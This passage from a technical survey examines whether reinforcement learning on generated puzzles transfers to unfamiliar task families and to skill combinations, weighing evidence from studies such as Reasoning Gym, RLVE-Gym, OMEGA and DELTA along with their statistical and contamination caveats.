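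Many models can already solve some held-out puzzles before reinforcement learning, because descriptions of Sudoku and similar games are common on the web. Showing that puzzle training transfers to new families therefore requires scores on those families from before and after the training.

### What makes two families different

Sudoku and Latin squares are separate families if rules define a family, but their solutions overlap. A Latin square is a grid in which every row and column contains each symbol once. Sudoku adds the same requirement for boxes, so every completed Sudoku is also a Latin square. On a four-by-four grid, half of all Latin squares (288 of 576) are valid Sudoku grids, so a model that had memorized those 288 grids would already have an answer to half of the Latin-square puzzles made from random grids. At nine by nine, only about one Latin square in 828,000 is a Sudoku grid,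 so memorized Sudoku grids are little help with Latin-square puzzles, though the same method of crossing off digits still works.

Countdown and arithmetic expressions are less alike. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 37 from 3, 5 and 8 with 5 × 8 − 3. In an arithmetic task, the expression is given and the solver only has to evaluate it. Countdown also requires a search, and with six numbers there are about 31 million ways to order them, choose the operations and place the brackets. A model trained on Countdown has already practised evaluating many expressions, so arithmetic would be a poor held-out family for it. Countdown would be a fairer test for a model trained on arithmetic.

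Rewording a puzzle does not create a new task family. In a classic logic puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is who. The generator that Stojanovski and colleagues provide sometimes calls them sages and fools, which changes neither the rules nor the method. Closely related puzzles can also have prompts with almost nothing in common. For example, solving a nine-by-nine Sudoku is equivalent to coloring 81 points with nine colors, where a few points are already colored and no two points joined by one of the 810 connections may match.

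| Practised task | Test task | Rules | Useful method | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Latin squares | One constraint fewer | Nearly the same | Similar |
| Arithmetic expressions | Countdown | Different | Same calculations, plus a search | Partly similar |
| Knights and knaves | Sages and fools | Same | Same | New names |
| Sudoku grids | Sudoku as graph coloring | Equivalent | Same in principle | Almost entirely different |

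The solution method matters most for judging whether a test is new, but it is the hardest to establish, because a model may not solve a puzzle the way its designer expects. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that appearance is a poor substitute. They sorted the *TRON* environments, mainly by how the images look, into five groups (mathematics, spatial puzzles, counting, patterns and logic, and diagrams) and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-4B on each. If appearance determined transfer, each copy should have done best on outside benchmarks that looked like its training images. This happened on only one benchmark in ten.

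On maze puzzles, for example, the copy trained on mathematics gained 20.0 points and the copy trained on spatial puzzles gained 16.7. Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on the underlying capability than on the visual format. However, some of the margins are very small. The maze scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that the test had 30 puzzles and that the two copies' gains differed by one puzzle. On CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts, the mathematics copy scored 42.0% and the diagram copy scored 41.9%.

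The copy trained on patterns and logic is the most relevant to puzzle tests, since its training included Sudoku and other constraint puzzles. Its average over the outside benchmarks rose by only 0.15 points, compared with 1.98 for the copy trained on diagrams, so training on puzzles evidently does not always build a widely useful skill.

Designers need to judge which task families are related before they see the results. If they defined related families as those between which training transfers, any family that benefited from training would count as related, and no held-out family could ever show transfer.

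### Matching the held-out set to the claim

The argument from Kapoor and colleagues that a test should suit the claim applies to task families too: the more general the claimed ability, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. Their four levels of generality, devised for AI agents, correspond closely to tests on generated puzzles:

| Claim about the model | What Kapoor and colleagues would hold out | Puzzle equivalent | Agent benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
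|---|---|---|---|
| It handles one fixed distribution of problems | Samples from the same distribution | New Sudoku puzzles with the same settings | 1 of 1 |
| It handles one task as conditions change | Samples from a different distribution | Larger Sudoku grids | 3 of 6 |
| It handles any task in a domain | Whole tasks | Logic puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 1 of 8 |
| It handles tasks in any domain | Whole domains | Mathematics or programming after puzzle training | 0 of 2 |

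The last column comes from their survey of 17 benchmarks and includes any whose developers had only planned a suitable held-out set. They place the responsibility on benchmark developers because, they argue, it is easier to design a test that blocks shortcuts than to check every agent for them.

Success on a held-out task family supports a claim about that family's domain. If a model trained on Sudoku succeeds at Futoshiki, that is some evidence of its ability to solve grid puzzles. A claim about reasoning in general needs tests much further from the training tasks.

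### Training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments

The 2,500-problem test described earlier, from 50 randomly chosen *RLVE-Gym* environments, was of this kind. Zeng and colleagues spread its problems evenly over difficulty levels 0 to 4. They took the training sets from the other 350 environments, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones:

| Environments in the set | What the set added |
|---|---|
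| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Division, sorting and Euclid's game |
| 16 | Twelve more, including satisfiability, shortest paths and routes that visit every point once |
| 256 | Another 240, including Sudoku, antiderivatives and knapsack problems |

Zeng and colleagues trained four starting models separately on each set, using the same setup. Qwen2.5-7B-Base was a general model without further training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned from worked answers, and DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already gone through reinforcement learning. All four became more accurate on the held-out environments as the number of training environments grew.

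A larger supply of problems cannot explain this, because the multiplication generator alone can produce as many as a developer wants. Zeng and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than volume. They note that the developers of InternBootcamp, another library of verifiable tasks, also found that adding environments helped, but they object that the InternBootcamp evaluations did not guarantee that the test problems came from environments absent from training. A larger training set could therefore raise the score simply by including more of the tested families.

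The *RLVE* test avoids exact matches between training and test environments, but a random split does nothing to keep close relatives apart. The names of the environments suggest several:

| Held out for the test | In the set of 256 training environments |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
| MinimumSpanningTree | MinimumSpanningTreeCounting |
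| FutoshikiPuzzle | Sudoku |

Futoshiki is a Latin square with "greater than" signs between some of the cells, so much of the method for solving Sudoku also works on it. Environments with similar names can still differ, and you can only tell how alike two of them are by reading their code.

These relatives make the upward trend harder to interpret. If a held-out family has one close relative among the 350 other environments, and a developer picks n of the 350 at random for training, the chance of including that relative is n/350. This is 0.3% for one environment, 1.1% for 4, 4.6% for 16 and 73% for 256. With two close relatives, the chance of including at least one is 93% for 256 environments. Accuracy could therefore rise because the model reasons better in general, or because more of the test puzzles resemble puzzles it has trained on. An experimenter could separate these explanations by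 removing the relatives from training, or by comparing each family's gain with its similarity to the nearest training family.

The precision of the test depends more on the number of families (50) than on the number of problems (2,500), because the claim is about new families and training may help some far more than others. If the gains varied between families with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average gain would be at least 15/√50, or about 2.1 points, however many problems each family had. By comparison, if every problem were an independent sample, a score near 50% would have a standard error of one point.

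The study also used only one sequence of training sets. The smallest was always multiplication, and a different single environment might have transferred better or worse. The advantage of 256 environments over one is therefore easier to trust than any estimate of how much each extra environment adds.

### Transfer within and between *Reasoning Gym* categories

Stojanovski and colleagues ran smaller experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the first, they trained a copy of the model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. The results, in percent, were:

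| Category | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| Algorithmic | 52.3 | 59.7 | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 | 6.3 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 | 2.0 |

Each test had 50 problems. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true accuracy p and n problems, or about 7 points when p is 50% and n is 50. The 7.4-point gain in the algorithmic category is barely larger than this error, and the 2.0-point gain in cognition equals one problem in 50. Stojanovski and colleagues ran each experiment three times on the same problems, which reduces some of the randomness in the model's answers but not the variation due to which problems the test contains. Using the same problems before and after training makes the comparison somewhat more precise than the formula suggests.

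The five results are more convincing together than separately, because the chance that all five scores would rise if training had no effect is about 1 in 32. Some transfer therefore probably occurred, but the size of the gain in any one category is very uncertain. In games, the model's score rose from zero to 3.3%, which Stojanovski and colleagues take as a sign that training can "bootstrap entirely new reasoning capabilities". If 3.3% is an average over the three runs, it represents about five correct answers out of 150, which is too few to support such a broad conclusion.

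The second experiment used one category for training and others for testing. The four right-hand columns show changes in percentage points, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Test category | Score before training | Algebra training | Algorithmic training | Logic training | Games training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
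| ARC | 6.5% | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 16 combinations. The small losses on ARC tasks, where the model has to infer a rule from examples, suggest that the benefits don't extend to every kind of puzzle.

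Stojanovski and colleagues see the larger gains as strong evidence of transferable reasoning, but some tasks in different categories are more similar than the category labels suggest. The algorithmic training covered ten families, including base conversion and cryptarithms, in which letters stand for digits in a sum. To solve a cryptarithm, the model has to find unknown numbers that satisfy an equation, which is close to algebra.

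Better formatting may also account for part of the gains. During training, the model received up to 1.0 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for using the required format, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute some of the early rise in reward to learning the format. The transfer scores count only correct answers, but a verifier may reject a correct answer that it cannot parse. The geometry tasks require coordinates in a fixed form and decimals rounded to three places, so some of the rise from 0.8% to 23.2% could come from following such instructions. Testing a second copy of the model, trained only on the format reward, would show how much.

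### Transfer to mathematics and other outside benchmarks

Tests outside the puzzle libraries are closer to what people care about. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then gave them the full GSM8K and MATH tests:

| Model | GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt | MATH, with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% to 76.7% | 48.5% to 58.2% |
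| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% to 77.6% | 45.1% to 46.2% |

The standard error of each MATH score is about 0.7 points. Qwen's gain of 9.7 points is far too large to be chance, while Llama's gain of 1.1 points could easily be. The half-point gains on GSM8K are also within the margin of error. Qwen improved greatly only on MATH, where the prompt had no worked examples to show how to present the answer. This fits the formatting explanation, although MATH also contains harder problems, which may benefit more from training.

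Formatting is a less likely explanation for the 3.37-point average gain that Zeng and colleagues reported after training on all 400 environments, because their starting model had already been trained extensively on mathematics, programming and logic. The average covered six benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (a mathematics competition), *OMEGA*, OlympiadBench, LiveCodeBench and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Not all six are far from the training tasks. For example, *OMEGA* and *RLVE-Gym* both include tasks on greatest common divisors. LiveCodeBench is a better test of distant transfer because its tasks require working programs, while the puzzle environments require answers without running code.

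In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues studied transfer from puzzles to mathematics without using Qwen. They further trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on only constraint-satisfaction puzzles, then measured its pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Stage | Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After supervised training on puzzles | About 23% |
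| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | About 29% |
| With an added bonus for unusual correct answers | 36% |

They also sorted the model's reasoning steps into nine types and tracked how often each appeared. Supervised training introduced a range of steps, and reinforcement learning joined them into longer chains of calculating and checking. Reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or backtrack from a dead end, but the bonus restored those steps.

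A rise from 16% to 36% without any added mathematics problems is better evidence of transfer than a gain on another grid puzzle. But about a third of the rise came from supervised training, so reinforcement learning does not account for all of it. If a stronger model wrote the puzzle solutions used in the supervised stage, the trained model could have picked up general habits of reasoning from them. The starting model had also been through general instruction training, which may well have included mathematics, so the puzzles may have helped it use knowledge it already had.

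The gain at each step, six or seven points, is less certain than the total gain of 20 points. On a test of 100 problems, each score would have a standard error of four or five points, and the total gain would be more than three times the standard error of the difference. Pass@32 allows 32 attempts at each problem, so a user who asks once might see a much smaller improvement.

### Why gains on Qwen models need care

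Alibaba's Qwen models are a common choice for these experiments because they are freely available and respond well to reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Qwen models improved substantially on MATH problems even when the training rewards were random or favored wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models often gained little from the same treatment. A Qwen model's higher math score after puzzle training therefore does not prove that the puzzles taught it anything.

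Contamination is a separate concern. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH questions from only the first part of the text, which suggests that the questions were in the models' training data. If so, training on puzzles might make a model better at retrieving solutions it has already seen.

How researchers run a test can also affect scores more than training does. *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, discussed earlier, reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 62.2% on MATH before any further training. Stojanovski and colleagues measured 48.5% for the same model before puzzle training and 58.2% after it, which is still below the other paper's score for the untrained model. Differences in prompts, marking or the choice of questions could produce such a gap, and puzzle training may have helped the model overcome a difficulty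 with the prompts.

All four starting models in the *RLVE* experiment are also derived from Qwen. This matters less for the comparison between 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. If reinforcement learning of any kind improves a Qwen model, the benefit should appear with every training set, so it would not by itself explain why larger sets gave better results. The held-out puzzles were newly generated, which makes recall of published answers unlikely.

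The evidence from model families other than Qwen is mixed. Llama gained 1.1 points on MATH, within the margin of error, while the OLMo model made a large gain on OlymMATH-Hard. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B improved by an average of 3.13 points after training on *TRON*, slightly more than the two Qwen models, which improved by 2.62 and 2.50. Transfer is therefore not limited to Qwen, but an experiment that uses only Qwen needs a control, such as a second copy trained with random rewards.

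### The shrinking supply of unfamiliar families

The same puzzles appear in library after library, often under slightly different names:

| Puzzle | In *Reasoning Gym* | In *RLVE-Gym* | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes, used in training | *SynLogic*, *KORGym*, *TRON* |
| Countdown or 24-point | Yes | Yes, one version used in training and one held out | Seed1.5-Thinking's training |
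| Futoshiki | Yes | Yes, held out | – |
| Water jugs | Yes | Yes, held out | – |

This is partly because library developers draw on the same well-known puzzles and on each other's work. For instance, Zeng and colleagues say that some of their puzzle environments refer to earlier implementations, including those in *Enigmata*.

Holding out task families within one library does not ensure that they are new to a model trained on another. The ten families in the algorithmic training run by Stojanovski and colleagues included water-jug puzzles, which involve measuring a quantity by pouring between containers. A model from that run would already have practised one of the 50 families held out in the *RLVE* experiment. ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the four starting models in that experiment, had earlier logic training and may also have practised some of the 50. Comparing names alone would not settle whether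 families overlap, since one library calls the water-jug task "jugs" and the other calls it "JugPuzzle".

A tighter split would put all related families on the same side, for example by holding out every puzzle based on Latin squares, including Sudoku, Futoshiki and both skyscraper puzzles. Yang and colleagues automatically flag pairs of environments with similar images and prompts. This catches near-copies but would miss Sudoku rewritten as graph coloring, where only the appearance has changed, so someone still has to compare the rules and the likely solution methods.

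Each family, like the reserved environments in *RLVE-Gym*, can serve as a held-out test only until someone trains on it. Yang and colleagues recommend making the training set as diverse as possible, so that any capability an unseen task needs is probably "already in the mix". This is sensible for improving a model, but it leaves fewer unfamiliar families for testing. Keeping new families secret would slow this loss.

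A developer who wants to train on every environment can still estimate transfer by cross-validation. With 400 environments, the developer could make eight groups of 50, keeping related environments together, and train eight copies of the model. Each copy would train on seven groups and be tested on the remaining one, with a different group held out each time. At about 1,100 H100 hours per copy, the length of the main *RLVE* run from ProRL-1.5B-v2, the total would be roughly 8,800 hours. The average score would estimate how well the training method transfers to unfamiliar families, but it would not directly measure a final model trained on all 400 environments.

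## Compositional splits and how to build a fair one

When a model solves a puzzle from a held-out family, it is often unclear which of its practised skills helped. A compositional split is designed to make this clear. The designer picks two or more primitive skills, each a single operation or strategy that a model can practise separately. With two skills, A and B, the model trains on some problems that need only A and others that need only B, and is then tested on problems that need both. A high score suggests that the model can combine known methods in a new way.

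The idea of a compositional split predates reinforcement learning on puzzles. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) names three earlier tests, SCAN, CFQ and COGS, which check whether a language model can recombine familiar elements in new structures.

### From whole numbers to polynomials

Sun, Hu and colleagues included several compositional splits in *OMEGA*, the mathematics benchmark discussed earlier. One of them uses two training families.

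In the first, the solver must find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961. Euclid's algorithm produces the remainders 658, 329 and 0, so the answer is 329.

In the second, the solver must find the real roots of a polynomial, such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. The solver can try simple candidates until 5 works, divide out the factor (x − 5) and solve the remaining quadratic, whose roots are 3 and −4/9.

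The test problem then asks for the GCD of two polynomials:

f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

Euclid's algorithm works here too, with polynomial division in place of ordinary division. Dividing f by g leaves a remainder of 4x³ − x² + 4x − 1. Dividing g by that remainder leaves −63/16 × (x² + 1), which divides the previous remainder exactly. Constant factors don't matter, so the GCD is x² + 1.

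The polynomials f and g share the factor x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that only compared real roots would find 1 for f and 2 and −2 for g, and wrongly conclude that they share no factor. To get the right answer, the model has to apply the repeated division used in the first family to the polynomials in the second.

### Conditions for a fair split

The model must have mastered each skill before it is tested on problems that combine them. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that it lacks one of the skills. Two of the three construction principles in *OMEGA* address this by requiring that every skill in the test appear on its own in training, and that the training problems be hard enough for the model to learn something from them.

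A model may not master every skill covered in training, so its combined score has to be read against its single-skill scores. If a model succeeds at skill A with probability a and at skill B with probability b, and the two are independent, it will score about a × b if it combines them perfectly. That is 81% if it scores 90% on each skill, but only about 15% if it scores 70% on one and 22% on the other. An evaluator should compare the combined score with this product rather than with 100%, although the product is only a rough guide when the combined problems use harder or easier versions of each skill.

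The training data must also contain no problems that combine the skills, because practice at combining them can raise scores considerably. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on prompts that join existing problems, then tests them on prompts with one more level of composition. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.39%, compared with 40.27% for a copy trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.38% and 58.49%. The higher-scoring models had practised combining problems, so their scores do not measure what training on separate skills can achieve.

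Developers have good reason to train on combined environments. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* describes joining two environments whenever the output of one can serve as the input of the other. Training on combinations built from 50 environments gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning on 300. A combination that is new to one model may therefore be one that the next model has already trained on.

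A single generator can also contain hidden overlap. One of *OMEGA*'s root-finding problems asks for a root as a fraction n/m with gcd(n, m) = 1, so the solver must remove any common factor. That problem already uses a little of both skills, though not in the way the polynomial test does.

The remaining *OMEGA* principle is that the test must require the model to integrate skills. A prompt that asks for a GCD and, separately, for the roots of a polynomial is just two practised problems. Using the first answer as an input to the second problem makes the test slightly stricter, but each step is still familiar. *OMEGA* researcher Nouha Dziri (2025) describes the GCD-and-roots task as chained in this way in her announcement of the benchmark for the research institute Ai2, but her description does not match the polynomial example in the paper.

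Another *OMEGA* example shows integration more clearly. In the training puzzles, black and white chips lie on a five-by-five grid. All chips in a row or column share a colour, and no further chip can be added without breaking this rule. Given the colours of a few chips, the model must work out how many chips are on the grid. It can do this by finding the colour of each row and column, since a cell holds a chip exactly when its row and column have the same colour. The other training family involves counting cases to find probabilities.

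The test problem is to count the possible arrangements of chips on a grid. Choosing one of two colours for each of the five rows and five columns gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but some of these produce incomplete arrangements. If every row is white, for example, a black column would be empty and could take a white chip. To reach the correct count of (2⁵ − 2)² + 2 = 902, a model has to adapt its counting method to the rules of the grid.

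Finally, the designer has to control for length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) note in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse composition with the ability to handle longer problems. A model that becomes more reliable over long answers may improve on combined problems without getting better at combining skills.

Longer solutions can also make a capable model look weak, because errors add up. If a combined problem takes many more steps than the two separate problems together, the score will probably fall below a × b, even if the model can combine the skills.

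Each condition suggests a control run:

| Condition | Control run |
|---|---|
| The model has mastered each skill | Test it on new single-skill problems that are as hard as the parts of the combined ones |
| No training problem combines the skills | Remove any training problem whose solution uses both, retrain, and see whether the combined score falls |
| The test needs integration | Give the model correct answers to the separate parts. If it then solves nearly everything, the problems only join two answers |
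| Lengths match | Test it on single-skill problems with solutions as long as the combined ones |

As with held-out families, the evaluator also needs the starting model's score on the combined problems.

### *OMEGA*'s results on combined skills

*OMEGA* has seven compositional settings, each with its own pair of skills. Four of them use problems about the chance that shuffled letters stay in their original positions, so the settings overlap considerably. In each experiment, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 easy problems from each of two families, then tested it on each skill separately and on 20 to 50 problems that combined the two. They discuss the results for five of the settings.

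After training, scores on the separate skills often exceeded 69%. Scores on the combined problems rose by about 6 percentage points or less in most settings, and did not rise in the GCD-and-roots setting. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning fits the model to patterns within each skill instead of teaching it flexible strategies.

Two settings did better. One combined polygon rotation with counting letter patterns, and its test asked for the number of rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon. The other combined matrix rank with the letter-position problems. To find out whether the choice of skills mattered, Sun, Hu and colleagues retrained the model with one or both skills replaced and gave it the same combined tests:

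| Original skills | Before training | Original pair | One skill replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon rotation and letter patterns | 5% | 20% | 10% or 7% | 2% |
| Matrix rank and letter positions | 30% | 38% | 35% or 29% | 12% |

The original pair gave the best result both times, which suggests that relevant practice helped. But the researchers had chosen these settings because they showed the largest gains, so the comparison favored the original pairs. The tests were also so small that a rise from 30% to 38% is at most four more correct answers out of 50.

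The polygon setting also does not meet the mastery condition. Training raised the model's score on polygon rotation from 13% to around 70% or higher, but its score on letter patterns rose from 6% to only 22%. The model scored 20% on the combined problems, which is about what the separate scores predict, since their product is roughly 15% to 18%. The low combined score therefore need not mean that the model failed to combine the skills.

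The GCD-and-roots result is better evidence of a failure to combine skills because, according to the announcement, models often reached high accuracy on those two skills separately. Length could still partly explain the result, since the combined problems have no difficulty levels that an evaluator could match with the training problems. Faulty questions are a less likely cause, because OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, both from early 2025, did comparatively well on the polynomial and matrix combinations.

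### When the practised method stops working

*OMEGA* also contains what Sun, Hu and colleagues call transformative splits. The training and test problems come from the same family, but the method the model practised in training fails or becomes very cumbersome on the test problems, so the model has to find a different one.

For example, a training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. A solver can split this into cases by the number of c's. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Splitting into cases is impractical for a general n. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

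Across the seven such settings, training improved scores on the familiar problems, by 56 points for matrix rank, but accuracy on the test problems stayed low and was often 0%. The one notable improvement on the test problems was 10 points in a geometry setting, where the model still used the practised approach, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems.

A model can score 0% on a test this small and still be able to solve some problems of that kind. With 20 problems, a model that solves up to about 14% of such problems could plausibly get none right, and with 50 problems the figure is about 6%. A test on which almost every model scores zero also has little evaluation value, because it cannot separate models that are close to finding the new method from those that are far from it.

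In the matrix-rank setting, training lowered the model's score on the test problems from 70% to 40%. The published example is to find the rank of an n-by-n matrix with ones and zeros arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The intended insight is that the matrix is a sum of two simple matrices, so its rank is 2 whenever n is at least 2.

Sun, Hu and colleagues conclude that training can reinforce a habit at the expense of alternatives. That fits the fall, but the practised method, Gaussian elimination, would work on this example. The chessboard matrix has only two different rows, so elimination removes all the repeats at once. The model may instead have become used to small matrices of specific numbers and struggled with one defined by a formula, in which case the fall reflects narrow practice more than a failure of insight.

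### Bouncing balls in moving boxes

Some of the same researchers found much better recombination in a later benchmark, DELTA (Sun, Cao and colleagues). Besides the Manufactoria puzzles, DELTA includes a set of programming tasks called BouncingSim. Each prompt describes one or more balls bouncing inside polygonal containers, and the model writes a function that takes a time and returns the position of every ball. The function passes only if its output matches a physics simulation at every tested time.

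The scenes fall into six families, each with one complication: a rotating ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers or several balls. Balls are polygons too, so their rotation affects when they hit a wall. The benchmark's compositional split is designed to train a model on 1,000 problems where only the container rotates and 1,000 where only the ball rotates, then test it on 100 scenes where both rotate.

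In their broader main experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on all six families together, with 1,000 Basic-level problems from each. The combined scores they give in the text are for three other pairs: a container that both rotates and moves, a moving container with gravity, and several containers with several balls.

| Test scenes | Share of functions that passed after training |
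|---|---|
| One complication, Basic level | 70–85% |
| One complication, Easy level | 50–75% |
| One complication, Medium level | 15–50% |
| One complication, Hard level | Below 10% |
| Two complications, Basic level | 60–70% |
| Specially arranged periodic paths | Near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined scenes. After training, its scores on them were close to the product of its two single-skill scores, which is between 49% and 72% when each score is between 70% and 85%. Adding a second complication generally lowered its scores less than raising the difficulty of a single one to Medium.

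Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute the contrast with *OMEGA* to how the skills combine. In programming, a model can merge parts of a simulator, whereas the mathematics problems require it to invent a new step. The prompts support this explanation. Each one gives the formulas for motion and for reflection off a wall, then lists the containers, balls and forces. A program can handle a scene with both gravity and a moving container by updating the ball's path for gravity and the wall's position for the container's movement, then checking whether they touch. The time of each collision depends on both effects, but the program computes it when it runs, so the model doesn't need to invent a new step.

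DELTA also used a newer model and 6,000 training problems from six related families, while OMEGA used 1,000 problems from two families that often had little in common. Training on six kinds of scene may have encouraged DELTA's model to write one general simulator. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model on only the two skills in a combined scene and another on all six.

The periodic scenes are meant to require new insight. In one construction, a ball bounces back and forth between two nested polygons that rotate together. The path repeats only if the polygons turn through a multiple of 360°/n during each crossing, where n is the number of sides. But a model that writes an accurate simulator could predict this path without recognizing the pattern. The near-zero score could therefore come from errors in the model's programs that ordinary scenes did not expose, or from small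 errors that built up over repeated bounces.

### Who decides what counts as primitive

A compositional split depends on the designer's view of which skills are separate, but a model trained on most of the public web may have learned the tested combination before the experiment. For instance, finding the GCD of two polynomials is a standard exercise in algebra textbooks. For a model trained on many worked examples, it is one familiar procedure rather than a new combination of two skills.

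Three of the published compositional examples in *OMEGA*, about rectangles in a 12-sided polygon, chips on a grid and a coloured octagon, are questions from the 2024 AIME. Their solutions were online months before Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. Low scores suggest that the model did not simply recall the answers, but a high score would have been hard to interpret. A high score on BouncingSim would be similarly hard to interpret, because asking models to simulate a ball in a spinning shape was a popular informal test by early 2025.

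Earlier training can greatly change a network's score on a compositional split. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) trained small networks on four of 64 combinations of rules and tested them on new combinations. Networks with no other training scored 28.79%. Those that had first learned the primitive rules scored 57.97%, and pretraining on simple tasks raised the score to 86.79%. An evaluator who knew only about the four practised combinations would have misjudged how much the networks had learned from them.

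Test designers can hide familiar material from language models by using new words. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced certain words in compositional tests with meaningless strings. Pretrained models then scored lower, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from prior exposure to the words. The same uncertainty applies to people, since it is difficult to establish whether a task lies outside a lifetime of experience, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out.

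Manufactoria's invented notation applies this remedy to whole programs. No model could have seen a solution written in it before the benchmark appeared, so a split based on it would exclude memorized code but not familiar ideas. Before any training on the puzzles, the model proposed tracking how much of a string it had matched, a technique that many computer science courses teach.

An evaluator could still build a stricter split from these puzzles. One training family could require factories that accept tapes containing a given string, and the other, tapes representing a binary number above some limit. The test puzzles would require a factory that checks both conditions. Reading a symbol removes it from the tape, so the model could not just place one factory after the other. The combined factory would have to track both conditions at once or copy the tape while reading it. Since this factory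 would need more parts, the evaluator should also test the model on single-condition puzzles that need equally large factories.

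## Whether training on primitive skills produces their combinations

In the *OMEGA* experiments, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills and saw little improvement on most problems that needed both. The training never rewarded the models for combining the skills. Later studies have tested whether this explains the result, mostly using invented or very simple tasks so that the researchers know which skills a model has learned and which combinations it has practised. The studies reach different conclusions about how much reinforcement learning can add.

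### Combining invented string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) uses 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One removes adjacent repeats, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another adds the string's mirror image, which turns "tiheas" into "tiheassaehit". In the opposite order, the same two functions turn "tiheass" into "tiheasaehit", so a model has to know each function and apply them in the right order. The prompts use labels such as func_16, which don't reveal what a function does. A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem nests two, and so on.

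In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned all 25 functions by solving single-function problems with the code in the prompt, then training on its own correct answers with the code removed. In the second, the researchers split the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one group and tested it on the other. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had not practised nesting any of them.

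| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27–30% |
| Supervised training on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems also raised Level 4 accuracy from about 1% to 15%. So the model learned something about nesting that extended to new functions and greater depths, which it did not learn from supervised training on the same problems.

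Accumulated errors on individual functions cannot explain why the model trained on single functions failed to combine them. It answered about 90% of Level 1 problems correctly, so if it had combined functions perfectly, it would have scored about 81% at Level 2 and 73% at Level 3. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the wrong answers at Level 3. More than half of the single-function model's wrong answers ignored the nesting, and over 35% misread it. After training on two-function problems, none of the wrong answers ignored the nesting, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function.

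Even this model did worse at greater depths than its Level 2 score predicts. An accuracy of 64% on two functions implies 80% on each, and therefore about 51% on three. Longer strings may explain some of the shortfall. The first stage used strings of three to ten letters, but mirroring a ten-letter string and then doubling every letter produces one of 40 letters.

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on a mix of one- and two-function problems. At Level 5, the trained model led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. This widening gap is evidence that training did more than make existing correct answers more frequent. On many of the *Reasoning Gym* puzzles discussed earlier, by contrast, the original model caught up with ProRL as attempts increased.

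### Transfer from strings to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill of combining carries over to Countdown puzzles. They gave some models basic Countdown training in the first stage. All the reinforcement learning in the second stage used string problems.

| First stage | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy on three-number Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% |
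| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% |
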